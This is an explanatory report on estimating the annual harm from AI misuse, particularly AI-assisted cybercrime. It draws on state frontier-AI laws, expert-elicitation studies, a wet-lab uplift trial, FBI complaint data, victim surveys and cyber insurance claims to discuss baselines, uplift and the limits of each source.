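# Using incident records and provider data to estimate the harm from AI misuse

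## What a misuse estimate consists of and why expert judgement is not enough

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as having a chatbot write fraudulent emails. It excludes unintended harm, such as a company's chatbot giving a customer bad advice. A misuse estimate gives the amount of damage that misuse does in a year, in money, lives or another stated unit, and how much of that damage would have happened anyway. Most of the numbers now in use come from expert judgement. Estimates can also start from incident records, which are crime complaints, insurance claims, breach reports and other records of actual harm, and from telemetry, which is the data that AI providers and security firms collect automatically about how people use or attack their systems.

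### The decisions that need a number

AI companies publish safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards or to holding the model back. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is reached when a model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that such wording identifies the right concern but does not specify a quantity that can be enforced consistently.

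Legislators have been more specific about the size of harm. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose such a risk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same casualty and dollar figures, and neither state counts a fall in share value as damage. The New York bill amends the state's RAISE Act from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has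 also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Federal law may adopt the same figures as California and New York. A draft bill by the AI company Anthropic would let models be blocked only above 50 casualties or one billion dollars, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

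These laws specify how severe a harm must be but not how probable, since "foreseeable and material" is not a frequency. By contrast, US aviation regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes. No AI statute has an equivalent, so developers have to supply the likelihood themselves.

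The statutory threshold also leaves out most recorded misuse. It applies to single incidents, so ten thousand frauds of $200,000 each would cost two billion dollars without reaching it. It also covers only expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape from the control of the developer or user, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar theft in which a gang closely directs an AI system seems to fall outside the last category. Estimating the harm from misuse to society therefore requires a broader measure than the statutory one.

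### The formula

That measure is expected harm, the average harm per year that one would see if the same conditions held for many years:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate expected harm per year by multiplying the number of attempts, the success rate and the average harm per success, which is a standard method in risk management. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. The baseline is the expected harm when attackers make no or negligible use of AI. AI-enabled harm is the expected harm with AI minus this baseline, and "uplift" is the increase that AI causes in any of the factors.

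An invented example shows how the factors combine. Suppose that fraudsters without AI make 1,000 attempts a year on a group of firms, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs $50,000. The baseline harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $1 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts by half, to 1,500, and the success rate by half, to 3%, while the cost of a success stays the same, expected harm becomes 1,500 × 0.03 × $50,000, or $2.25 million a year. Expected harm more than doubles because the two increases multiply.

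The AI-enabled part is $1.25 million. Extra attempts at the old success rate account for $500,000, and the better success rate on the old number of attempts accounts for another $500,000. The remaining $250,000 arises only because both increased, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the uplift between attempts and success rate. An investigator would now see 45 successful frauds a year. AI may have played a part in every one, but 20 would have happened without it, so attributing all 45 to AI would overstate its effect by 80%.

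Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the three factors could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of eight. The number of attempts and the success rate must also use the same definition of "attempt". Counting each fraudulent email gives far more attempts, and a much lower success rate, than counting each campaign. Either definition works, but combining the number of attempts from one with the success rate from the other gives a meaningless estimate. The factors are also linked. If AI draws in unskilled attackers, attempts go up and the average success rate may go down, and firms that lose enough money will spend more on defence.

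To estimate how many incidents per year will cross the statutory line of a billion dollars, the last factor becomes the share of successes that cost more than that. The expected number is then attempts per year × probability of success × that share. With 45 successes a year and a share of one in 100,000, this comes to 0.00045, or about one such incident in 2,200 years. Ordinary claims and complaints can give a good estimate of the average cost of a success but still be of little help in estimating this share.

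The baseline, meaning what would happen without AI, is getting harder to observe. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the methodology paper, built its baselines for cyberattacks mostly from statistics covering the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks made without AI to become increasingly hard to identify as attackers work AI into their operations in ways that outsiders cannot see. They suggest that an experiment with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure uplift.

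### What experts can supply

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting experts to estimate probabilities or quantities and state how uncertain they are. The nuclear industry has long used it for failures too rare to count. In the Delphi procedure, the most common form, each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then compares the estimates and discusses the reasons for them, and each expert makes a final set alone. The discussion can reveal that someone misread a question or knew a fact the others didn't.

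SaferAI ran a study of this type on AI-assisted cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one of SaferAI's nine risk models, a ransomware attack on a small enterprise by attackers in the middle of a five-step scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. The experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. For each answer, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Ten factors at five levels of difficulty make 50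 such answers per round. To reduce the experts' work, the team skipped any factor whose baseline probability was already 85% or more.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about the probability that a step of the attack would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities did not. Murray and colleagues note that the wider spread on quantities may partly be an artefact of the scale, because a probability cannot exceed 1 but a number of attackers has no upper limit. The scale can also make disagreement about probabilities look less important than it is. Two experts who answer 2% and 6% look close together on a scale from 0 to 1, yet their answers change the final product threefold.

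There are other reasons to treat the estimates with caution. Experts whose best guesses are far from everyone else's should presumably report more uncertainty. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and their reported uncertainty ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some of the nine gave outlying estimates without being any less sure of them. One expert's figure for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. In the combined distribution of total risk, the mean was above the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high values determined the average. With only nine experts, those values could have come from one or two people.

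The team also asked a language model the same questions, prompting it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the resulting totals could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

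The pattern is still useful because judgement was least settled on the number of attempts and the damage done, which both leave evidence that people can count. A record of last year's financial losses from ransomware can't establish what a stronger AI system would do, but it can at least give experts a common starting point.

There is disagreement about which questions to ask experts. SaferAI's researchers prefer narrow ones, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, because experts told them that these are easier to reason about and because the answers show exactly where experts differ. Critics reply that experts can agree on every narrow fact and still disagree about the total, and that multiplying the narrow estimates hides this disagreement in a structure the organisers chose. They add that the result can miss effects such as attackers moving to whatever proves profitable.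 SaferAI has not yet tested the two approaches against each other, though its researchers hope to.

### How forecasts have turned out

Forecasts about AI misuse are rarely tested against outcomes that could prove them wrong. The best-documented exception comes from biology. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work. That summer Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to try tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models.

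In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a wet lab study before they were known. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a track record of accurate predictions. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the two groups was well within what chance could produce. Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The three groups of forecasters were small, and Parry and colleagues call the differences between them somewhat noisy.

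The median forecasts suggest that virologists and superforecasters made different mistakes. Virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do in both groups, but their forecasts imply that AI raises success by only a third. Superforecasters were nearly right about the internet-only group but expected AI to double its success rate. Uplift depends on the comparison between the groups, so the forecasters who were worst overall were not clearly the worst at predicting uplift.

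The trial also doesn't rule out a doubling. Its percentages correspond to about four successful people in one group and five in the other, and with counts that small, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial does rule out anything like 27% of the AI group succeeding, which would have been about 21 people. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly reports some confidence that there was no large effect, and signs of modest help on individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a repeat with current ones could come out differently.

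Applying a single discount to expert forecasts would not correct them, because forecasters have erred in both directions. They overestimated how much AI would help novices in practice in this one trial, but Parry and colleagues also note that AI performance on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

Forecasts of the final harm are even harder to check. The same 77 people estimated the probability that, in 2028, a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Every estimate in that range makes such an outbreak unlikely, so a year without one would not show whose estimate was right. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised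 it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, but that does not show whether they became more accurate.

### What records cannot do without experts

Records cover the past, so someone has to judge whether they still apply. Insurance claims from 2023 reflect attacks made with weaker tools against firms with different defences. A company deciding whether to release a much stronger model cannot wait months or years for the complaints it may lead to. Jackson and colleagues list other problems with records: reporting biases, damage figures that vary widely between sources, and entries too coarse to show what the AI system contributed. The common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not note AI involvement, even where other sources confirm it.

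According to the same workshop paper, experts in turn struggle to give informed judgements without prior data to calibrate on. This suggests taking the starting value from the record and asking experts how far conditions have moved since, and why. Later records can then test their answer. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not move, that is a plain reason to review the model. Flat figures would not be enough to refute the prediction, since defences may have improved in the meantime, but whoever made it would have to say so.

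The kinds of record that bear on each factor are as follows.

| Factor | Kinds of record |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Security firms' telemetry, AI providers' abuse records, victim surveys |
| Probability of success | Vulnerability exploitation statistics, breach reports, victim surveys |
| Harm per success | Insurance claims, crime complaints, victim surveys, breach reports |
| Change in any factor due to AI | AI providers' abuse records, AI incident databases, controlled trials |

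## Estimating total losses before AI is considered

Many attackers now use AI, so nobody can directly observe the baseline, meaning the harm that would occur without AI. The practical starting point is total cybercrime losses, preferably from the years before AI use became common. Published global totals range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, largely because their sources count different things.

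### What complaints, surveys and breach collections count

The best-known figure comes from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports from anyone who fills in a form on its website. Most of these people are in the United States. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* gives 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for 2025. Fraud makes up almost 85% of the losses, and investment scams alone account for $8.6 billion, so the total mostly measures losses from scams rather than hacking.

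The average loss of $20,699 per complaint includes many complaints from people who lost nothing. In 2024, only about 256,000 of nearly 860,000 complaints involved a loss, and the average among those was about $65,000. The published total may also be too high, because banks and the FBI sometimes freeze or recover stolen funds after the victim has filed, and it is unclear how fully the total accounts for this.

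In a victim survey, researchers ask randomly chosen people or firms whether they have been victims, so the results include those who never complained to anyone. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs one every year. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses, of which 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, equivalent to about 612,000 firms nationwide. Half of the affected firms had experienced only phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or money. Just 19% had a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost access to files. The survey leaves out sole traders and most public bodies. Firms also can't report attacks they never noticed, and the costs they give are their own estimates.

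Verizon, a US telecoms company, collects cases that specialists have already worked on. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers, supplied anonymised cases for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), and Verizon coded them in a common format. The collection covers more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, meaning that data definitely reached someone unauthorised.

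These cases include far more detail about how attackers got in than complaint forms do, but they are not a random sample. A case typically enters the data because the victim called in a specialist, made an insurance claim or went to the police, so serious attacks are probably overrepresented. The number of breaches is the highest Verizon has examined, but it would also rise if more contributors joined or existing ones sent more cases, so it can't be used as the numerator of a breach rate.

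Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows how far apart the sources can be.

| Source | How an event gets in | What is missing | Ransomware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI (IC3) | The victim files a complaint | Victims who don't file, most victims abroad | 0.4% of complaints |
| DSIT | A randomly chosen firm recalls it | Sole traders, most public bodies, unnoticed attacks | About 2% of firms with a breach or attack |
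| Verizon | A contributor handled the case and shared it | Cases no contributor handled | 48% of breaches |

### Why $32 million is not the cost of ransomware

IC3 received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32.3 million. That is about $9,000 per complaint and 0.15% of all losses reported to IC3, which would make ransomware a minor problem if the figures were taken at face value.

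A comparison with Verizon's cases shows that the ransomware loss reported to IC3 is much too low. In those cases, 31% of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was $139,875. If the same share of IC3 complainants had paid that amount, ransoms alone would have come to about $157 million, nearly five times the reported loss. Verizon's victims may be larger organisations than IC3's, so this is only a rough check.

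The FBI says its loss figure does not normally include lost business, time, wages, files or equipment, or the cost of outside specialists who repair the damage. Some victims give no amount, and others report to an FBI field office instead of IC3, so their losses are also missing from IC3's total.

The number of victims is probably too low as well. About 1% of UK businesses told DSIT that they had experienced a ransomware attack, which would be roughly 14,000 firms in an economy about an eighth the size of the American one. Some of those attacks will have failed, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding, but even 0.5%, or 7,000 firms, would be about twice the number of ransomware complaints to IC3.

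The $32 million figure therefore needs two corrections, one for victims who don't report and one for kinds of cost that the reports leave out. Multiplying it by ten, on the assumption that one victim in ten reports, would correct only for the missing victims. The result would still include almost nothing for downtime, which can cost a firm more than the ransom.

### GovAI's estimate, step by step

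In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, estimated a worldwide baseline for cybercrime losses specifically to judge AI risk. They reviewed 27 estimates, taking seven directly from the original sources and calculating the other 20 from complaints, surveys, payments to criminals' cryptocurrency wallets and similar data.

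The highest figure, $22.5 trillion, came from Dreyer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in 2018. They took the share of revenue companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applied it to whole sectors of the economy. But those incidents were recorded because they were unusually costly, and most companies don't suffer one in a given year. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the result would be about 22% of world GDP, and treat it as a theoretical maximum.

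Scaling up the $16.6 billion in losses reported to IC3 in 2024 gives a more plausible but very imprecise estimate. If victims report one loss in ten, and losses in other countries are proportional to GDP, the world total is $16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 (the ratio of world GDP to US GDP), or about $630 billion. If victims report nine losses in ten, it is about $70 billion. The team preferred to start from victim surveys, which do not depend on the reporting rate.

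**Individuals.** Breen, Herley and Redmiles surveyed about 10,000 US adults in 2020 on six kinds of cybercrime, including card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. Multiplying the share of people affected by the average loss for each crime, and adding up the results, gives $49 per adult per year. Lukosiute and colleagues then adjusted for inflation (1.25), divided by the share of cybercrime against individuals that the six kinds represent (30%), multiplied by the number of US adults, and scaled from US to world GDP:

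$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

The survey's age is partly an advantage, since few criminals can have had useful generative AI in 2020. But the survey predates much of the growth in cryptocurrency scams, and the 30% depends on the mix of crimes. The same report gives a coverage of 14% for 2024, which would raise the estimate of individual losses to about $444 billion.

Both percentages are shares of complaints, and the team acknowledges that shares of money lost might be more appropriate. In IC3's 2025 data, the closest matching categories make up only about 5% of losses, and dividing by 5% would put individuals' losses above $1 trillion. That is almost certainly too high, because few victims of card fraud report it to IC3. The survey implies that nearly three million US adults a year lose money to bank or card fraud, but IC3 received only 18,774 complaints about card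 and cheque fraud in 2025.

**Businesses.** The business figure comes from the 2025 edition of the DSIT survey, with interviews from late 2024. In that edition 43% of firms had a breach or attack, 16% of those had a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost the firms with a bad outcome £8,260 on average. Multiplied together and converted to dollars, this is about $726 per UK business, counting the businesses that lost nothing. The rest is scaling:

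$726 × 3 × 1.43 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

The factor of 3 accounts for incidents other than the worst one, 1.43 million is the number of UK businesses with employees, the factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, and the factor of 32 scales the UK total to the world by GDP. Lukosiute and colleagues round the result to $200 billion.

The factor of 3 is a guess. If the worst incident were a firm's only cost, the factor would be 1 and the total about $60 billion. The team estimates that a typical affected firm has about 20 attacks a year. If every one were as bad as the worst, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. The team argues that the total is closer to the low end because a firm's worst incident probably accounts for much of its yearly loss. That seems right, but a factor of 2 or 5 would fit the argument about as well as 3. The 1.8 is probably too high because it is based on treating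 government spending as a share of economic activity, although much of that spending is pensions and benefits.

**Defence.** Three market research firms put worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion, without publishing their methods. The team took $200 billion as a midpoint. Some of this money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the figure for business losses already includes. The team had no data on how much, so they counted half of the $200 billion.

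The three parts add up to about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The interval appears to be a judgement, since the team gives no calculation for it.

Scaling to the world multiplies business losses by 32, so about 97% of the business total relates to countries where DSIT interviewed nobody. Losses are not necessarily proportional to GDP. For example, Lukosiute and colleagues cite a finding by the security firm Kaspersky that ransomware is less frequent than average in Russia and nearby countries, probably because many of the gangs operate from there.

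The total omits several costs, including stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations, loss of trust in online services and harm to national security. It also omits the distress of victims and the harm to people whom traffickers force to work in scam compounds. The team thinks these costs may well exceed the ones it counted.

### How a few answers can drive the total

The business estimate depends on an average of £8,260, which could change a lot if a few firms answered differently. In the newest edition of the survey, the median cost of the worst incident among firms with a bad outcome was £560, and 95% of those firms put the cost at £15,000 or less. An average well above the median means a few very large answers supply much of the total.

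Only 169 firms in the new edition had a bad outcome and gave a cost. If one of them had reported a loss of £1 million, the simple average would have risen by about £5,900, and the multiplications above would have turned that increase into nearly $130 billion of worldwide damage. DSIT weights its answers by firm size, which would shrink the effect if the firm were large, but a single interview could still noticeably change a global estimate.

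The average can also be too low. Fewer than 80 of the firms with cost data in the 2025 edition were large, which DSIT defines as having at least 250 employees. Some UK companies have more than 100,000. If the sample included none of these very large companies, or none that had a bad year, the average would miss the biggest losses.

The survey of individuals has a milder version of the problem. Bank and card fraud makes up $38 of the $49 per adult, but only about 1% of respondents, roughly 110 people, had lost money that way. More than three quarters of the starting figure therefore comes from their answers.

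DSIT has stopped publishing average costs because it considers them unreliable, since a few large losses dominate them, and because it wants to avoid exposing the firms concerned. The median describes the typical firm well but can't be used to estimate a total. It was £0 among all firms with a breach or attack, so multiplying it by the number of firms would give £0. Nobody can therefore repeat GovAI's business calculation with the published results of the new edition, and there is no obvious later estimate to compare with the best available baseline.

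### Whether a rise due to AI would show

If AI increased the damage from cybercrime by 20%, a baseline of $500 billion a year would rise by $100 billion, which is about the scale of harm that OpenAI's safety framework treats as catastrophic ("hundreds of billions" of dollars). The new total of $600 billion would still be well within the original range of estimates, $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that such totals are too uncertain for anyone to detect a gradual increase due to AI.

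Their conclusion holds, but the width of the interval is not the best reason for it. Much of the uncertainty comes from multipliers that would be the same every year. If the true allowance for further incidents is 2 and not 3, the business total is 50% too high every year, but the percentage change from year to year is still correct. Detecting a change requires a series that is consistent over time, even if its level is wrong.

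The available series are not steady enough. Losses reported to IC3 have grown every year since 2020, at very uneven rates.

| Year | Losses reported to IC3 | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

The 26% rise in losses in 2025 includes every cause. Complaints rose by about 17% and the average loss per complaint by about 7%. Complaints can rise because there is more crime or because more people know about IC3. If AI had added 20% to losses in that year alone, growth without it would have been about 5%, which would be unusually slow, but the data don't rule it out. If AI had added the same 20% gradually over four years, it would have contributed less than five percentage points a year, far less than the ordinary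 variation in the table.

Victim surveys avoid the problem of changing reporting habits, but their samples are too small to detect moderate changes in how many firms suffer harm, let alone in how much they lose. Between the last two editions of the DSIT survey, the share of affected businesses that had a bad outcome rose from 16% to 19%. That is a relative rise of almost a fifth, about as large as the AI effect in question. DSIT describes the two results as consistent with each other, because a difference of that size could easily come from the choice of firms interviewed. The survey can detect large changes in how many firms are affected. The year before, it showed a fall in the share of firms with any breach or attack, from 50% to 43%.

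Even a clear jump in total losses would not be enough to establish its cause. Cryptocurrency scams have grown for reasons that include forced labour in Southeast Asia. The FBI tags complaints that mention AI, but a mention does not show that AI made the loss larger. Defenders use AI too, and if it helped them as much as it helped attackers, losses would stay flat even if both effects were large. GovAI also counts defence spending as damage, so firms that bought more protection out of fear of AI would push the total up even if they lost less to criminals.

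So whether total losses stay flat or rise is only weak evidence about whether AI is harmful. The baseline is useful for converting a percentage increase estimated from another source into dollars. If experiments or case records suggested that AI raises losses by 20%, the extra damage would be about $100 billion on the central estimate, and between $20 billion and $200 billion across the interval. For AI to add $100 billion in damage, losses would have to rise by 10% if the baseline is $1 trillion, or double if it is $100 billion. On the central estimate, an increase of only 0.2% adds $1 billion.

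AI's effect is more likely to be visible in loss data for a single type of crime, such as business email compromise, than in the total. In this crime, criminals impersonate a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, and AI-written messages and cloned voices seem well suited to the task. Reported losses from it rose about 11%, from $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.0 billion in 2025, while IC3's total doubled. A sudden 20% increase would therefore be much easier to see in these losses than in the total.

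Lukosiute and colleagues also suggest tracking a representative set of crimes through non-financial signals, such as AI-generated code in malicious software or changes in how many workers scam operations employ. A standing panel of experts would use all the signals together to judge whether damage from a given crime had risen by, say, 20%. This relies on expert judgement again, but the panel would estimate the effect on one crime at a time, with fresh evidence about each.

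## Estimating the cost of one incident from insurance claims and surveys

Complaint forms leave out most of what an attack costs, and victim surveys reach too few firms with large losses to give a stable average. Insurance claims are better in both respects because an insurer handles hundreds or thousands of cases and checks the amounts before it pays. An insurer also knows how many policies it has sold, so it can separate frequency (the number of claims per policy) from severity (the average cost per claim).

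### Frequency times severity

Coalition, which sells cyber insurance in five countries, had a claims rate of 1.54% in 2025 and an average loss of $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Multiplying the two gives the expected loss per policy:

1.54% × $116,000 ≈ $1,800 a year

The same calculation works for each type of attack. The row for other claims is the total minus the three main types.

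| Type of claim | Claims per 100 policies | Average loss | Expected loss per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 0.47 | $27,000 | $130 |
| Funds transfer fraud | 0.42 | $141,000 | $590 |
| Ransomware | 0.32 | $262,000 | $840 |
| Other | 0.33 | about $70,000 | $230 |

Ransomware makes up about a fifth of the claims but nearly half of the expected loss. The figure for business email compromise is low partly because Coalition counts a theft as funds transfer fraud when a criminal breaks into a mailbox and then diverts a payment. The FBI counts such a theft as business email compromise.

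Claim frequency at Coalition rose by 3% between 2024 and 2025, but the average loss per claim fell by 19%. The expected loss per policy therefore fell by about 17%.

Premiums offer a rough check on the $1,800. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports that US insurers charged an average of $2,287 for a primary cyber policy. Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) puts the cost of claims at about 53% of premiums across the US cyber market in 2025. That would be about $1,200 in claims per policy, which is reasonably close to $1,800 given that Coalition also operates in other countries.

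Claim frequency and average severity must refer to the same kind of claim. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), from an insurer whose clients have average revenue of about $2 billion, gives a frequency of 45.9 claims per 100 policies for the first half of 2026. Only 3.4% of those claims had led to a loss, and the average severity of $470,000 covers only the claims that had. The expected loss is therefore 45.9% × 3.4% × $470,000, or about $7,300 per policy for the half-year. Leaving out the 3.4% would give about $216,000.

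### How much the size of the firm matters

Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) divides its US clients by annual revenue. Multiplying its frequencies by its severities gives the last column.

| Revenue | Year | Claims per 100 policies | Average cost per claim | Expected cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 2024 | 1.2 | $215,000 | $2,600 |
| | 2025 | 1.4 | $142,000 | $2,000 |
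| $100 million to $1 billion | 2024 | 6.0 | $619,000 | $37,000 |
| | 2025 | 5.2 | $759,000 | $40,000 |
| Over $1 billion | 2024 | 15.2 | $2.2 million | $336,000 |
| | 2025 | 10.0 | $4.4 million | $441,000 |

For the smallest firms, Chubb's $2,000 is close to Coalition's $1,800. For the largest, frequency fell by a third but severity doubled, so the expected cost rose by 31%. Anyone who looked only at the number of claims would have wrongly concluded that large firms had become safer to insure.

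The two insurers' figures are closer for frequency than for severity. Coalition's clients with revenue above $100 million made 5.7 claims per 100 policies, close to Chubb's 5.2 for mid-sized firms, but their average loss was $268,000 against Chubb's $759,000. Legal costs may explain part of the difference in losses. Chubb's table covers only the United States, and the company says its claims in Europe and the UK are cheaper largely because hardly any involve third-party lawsuits.

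### Why IBM's average is 43 times Coalition's

IBM publishes the best-known survey of breach costs. The latest edition (IBM, 2026) found an average cost of $4.99 million across 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Its headline figure of $6 million covers only malicious breaches in which the attacker used AI. That is about fifty times Coalition's average, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Coalition's covers all claims.

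Much of the 43-fold gap probably comes from differences in the size of the organisations. Coalition's overall claims rate of 1.54% is close to the 1.21% for its clients with revenue under $25 million, so most of its clients must be small. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) analysed 10,402 claims from many insurers and found that an incident cost $264,000 on average at firms with revenue under $2 billion and $10.3 million at larger ones, a 39-fold difference. At firms with revenue between $2 billion and $10 billion, the average was $5.1 million, almost the same as IBM's.

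The two companies also count different events. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines a breach as an event that puts confidential records at risk, and it includes only breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. Email compromise and transfer fraud make up 58% of Coalition's claims, and many of these cases would expose too few records to qualify. Comparing IBM's average with Coalition's ransomware claims alone reduces the gap to 19-fold. IBM's upper limit also narrows the gap, because it excludes breaches that expose millions of people.

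Besides investigation, notification and legal expenses, IBM's total includes costs that an insurer may never see, namely staff time, damage to reputation and the value of lost customers. Interviewees estimate the costs by marking a position on a number line, and the researchers extrapolate the value of lost customers. These additional costs are real, so an estimate of total harm should include them, but nobody has audited them as an insurer audits an invoice.

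These differences overlap, because large firms also have more records and more customers to lose, so the 43 cannot be split into separate factors. IBM's average can mislead when applied to small firms. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025), a summary of the same data, only 66 of 8,936 incidents at firms with revenue under $2 billion cost $5 million or more. At such firms, roughly 1 incident in 135 costs as much as IBM's average.

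All 602 organisations in IBM's survey had a breach, so it can't be used to estimate how often breaches happen. IBM also says that its sampling methods "weren't scientific" and that nobody can calculate margins of error from the data, so there is no way to tell whether the 12% rise in the average since the previous edition reflects costlier breaches or a different set of organisations.

Insurers argue that their records are more reliable than this. Mark Greisiger, the president of NetDiligence, said that analysing thousands of actual claims helps the industry "move beyond guesswork" (NetDiligence, 2025). The argument holds for the amounts paid, but the publishers also have something to sell. Coalition presents falling losses as proof that its service works, while IBM, which sells security products, reports that companies using AI in their security operations save almost $2 million per breach.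 The sponsors of NetDiligence's study include firms that investigate breaches and defend the victims in court. Coalition's low average and IBM's high one each suit the company that publishes it, which is a reason to check what each figure includes, though neither is necessarily wrong.

### What claims leave out

**Victims without insurance.** Few small and medium-sized firms buy cyber insurance, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an international association of insurers. More than half of the roughly 4.7 million US cyber policies are add-ons to other business policies, with an average premium of $151, which presumably buys little cover. Business claims also leave out private individuals, including victims of investment scams.

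The policyholder pays the part of any loss that falls below the deductible. In NetDiligence's data, the average deductible at large companies rose from $1.1 million in 2020 to $3.9 million in 2024.

Higher deductibles can lower the reported frequency of incidents and raise their average severity even when attacks stay the same. Suppose ten companies suffer losses, five of $1 million and five of $6 million. Without a deductible, the insurer sees ten incidents averaging $3.5 million. With a $2 million deductible, it may hear only about the five larger ones, so frequency halves and severity rises by 71%, to $6 million. Chubb's figures for large firms show the same pattern. Chubb attributes the higher severity to business interruption and litigation, but its figures can't rule out that higher deductibles contributed.

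Policies that cover lost business also have a waiting period, which works like a deductible measured in hours. In 2026, an attack took the learning platform Canvas offline and disrupted teaching at an important point in the academic year. The outage ended within the usual waiting periods, so the insurer Resilience received no claims for lost business.

**Losses above the limit or outside the policy.** NetDiligence found that insurers paid 69% of the total cost of incidents at firms with revenue under $2 billion and 27% at larger firms. (Its overall figure of 32% is hard to reconcile with these two, since each group accounts for about half of all costs.) The broker Willis, however, says that insurance adequately covers more than 95% of average data breach losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). Both could be right if most losses fit within the limits and a few far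 exceed them. Chubb has lowered the limits it offers since 2021, so it may be paying a smaller share of the largest losses. Some incidents fall outside the policy entirely. Pain and Romanosky cite a broker's data in which 92% of the potential losses that clients reported were within their coverage.

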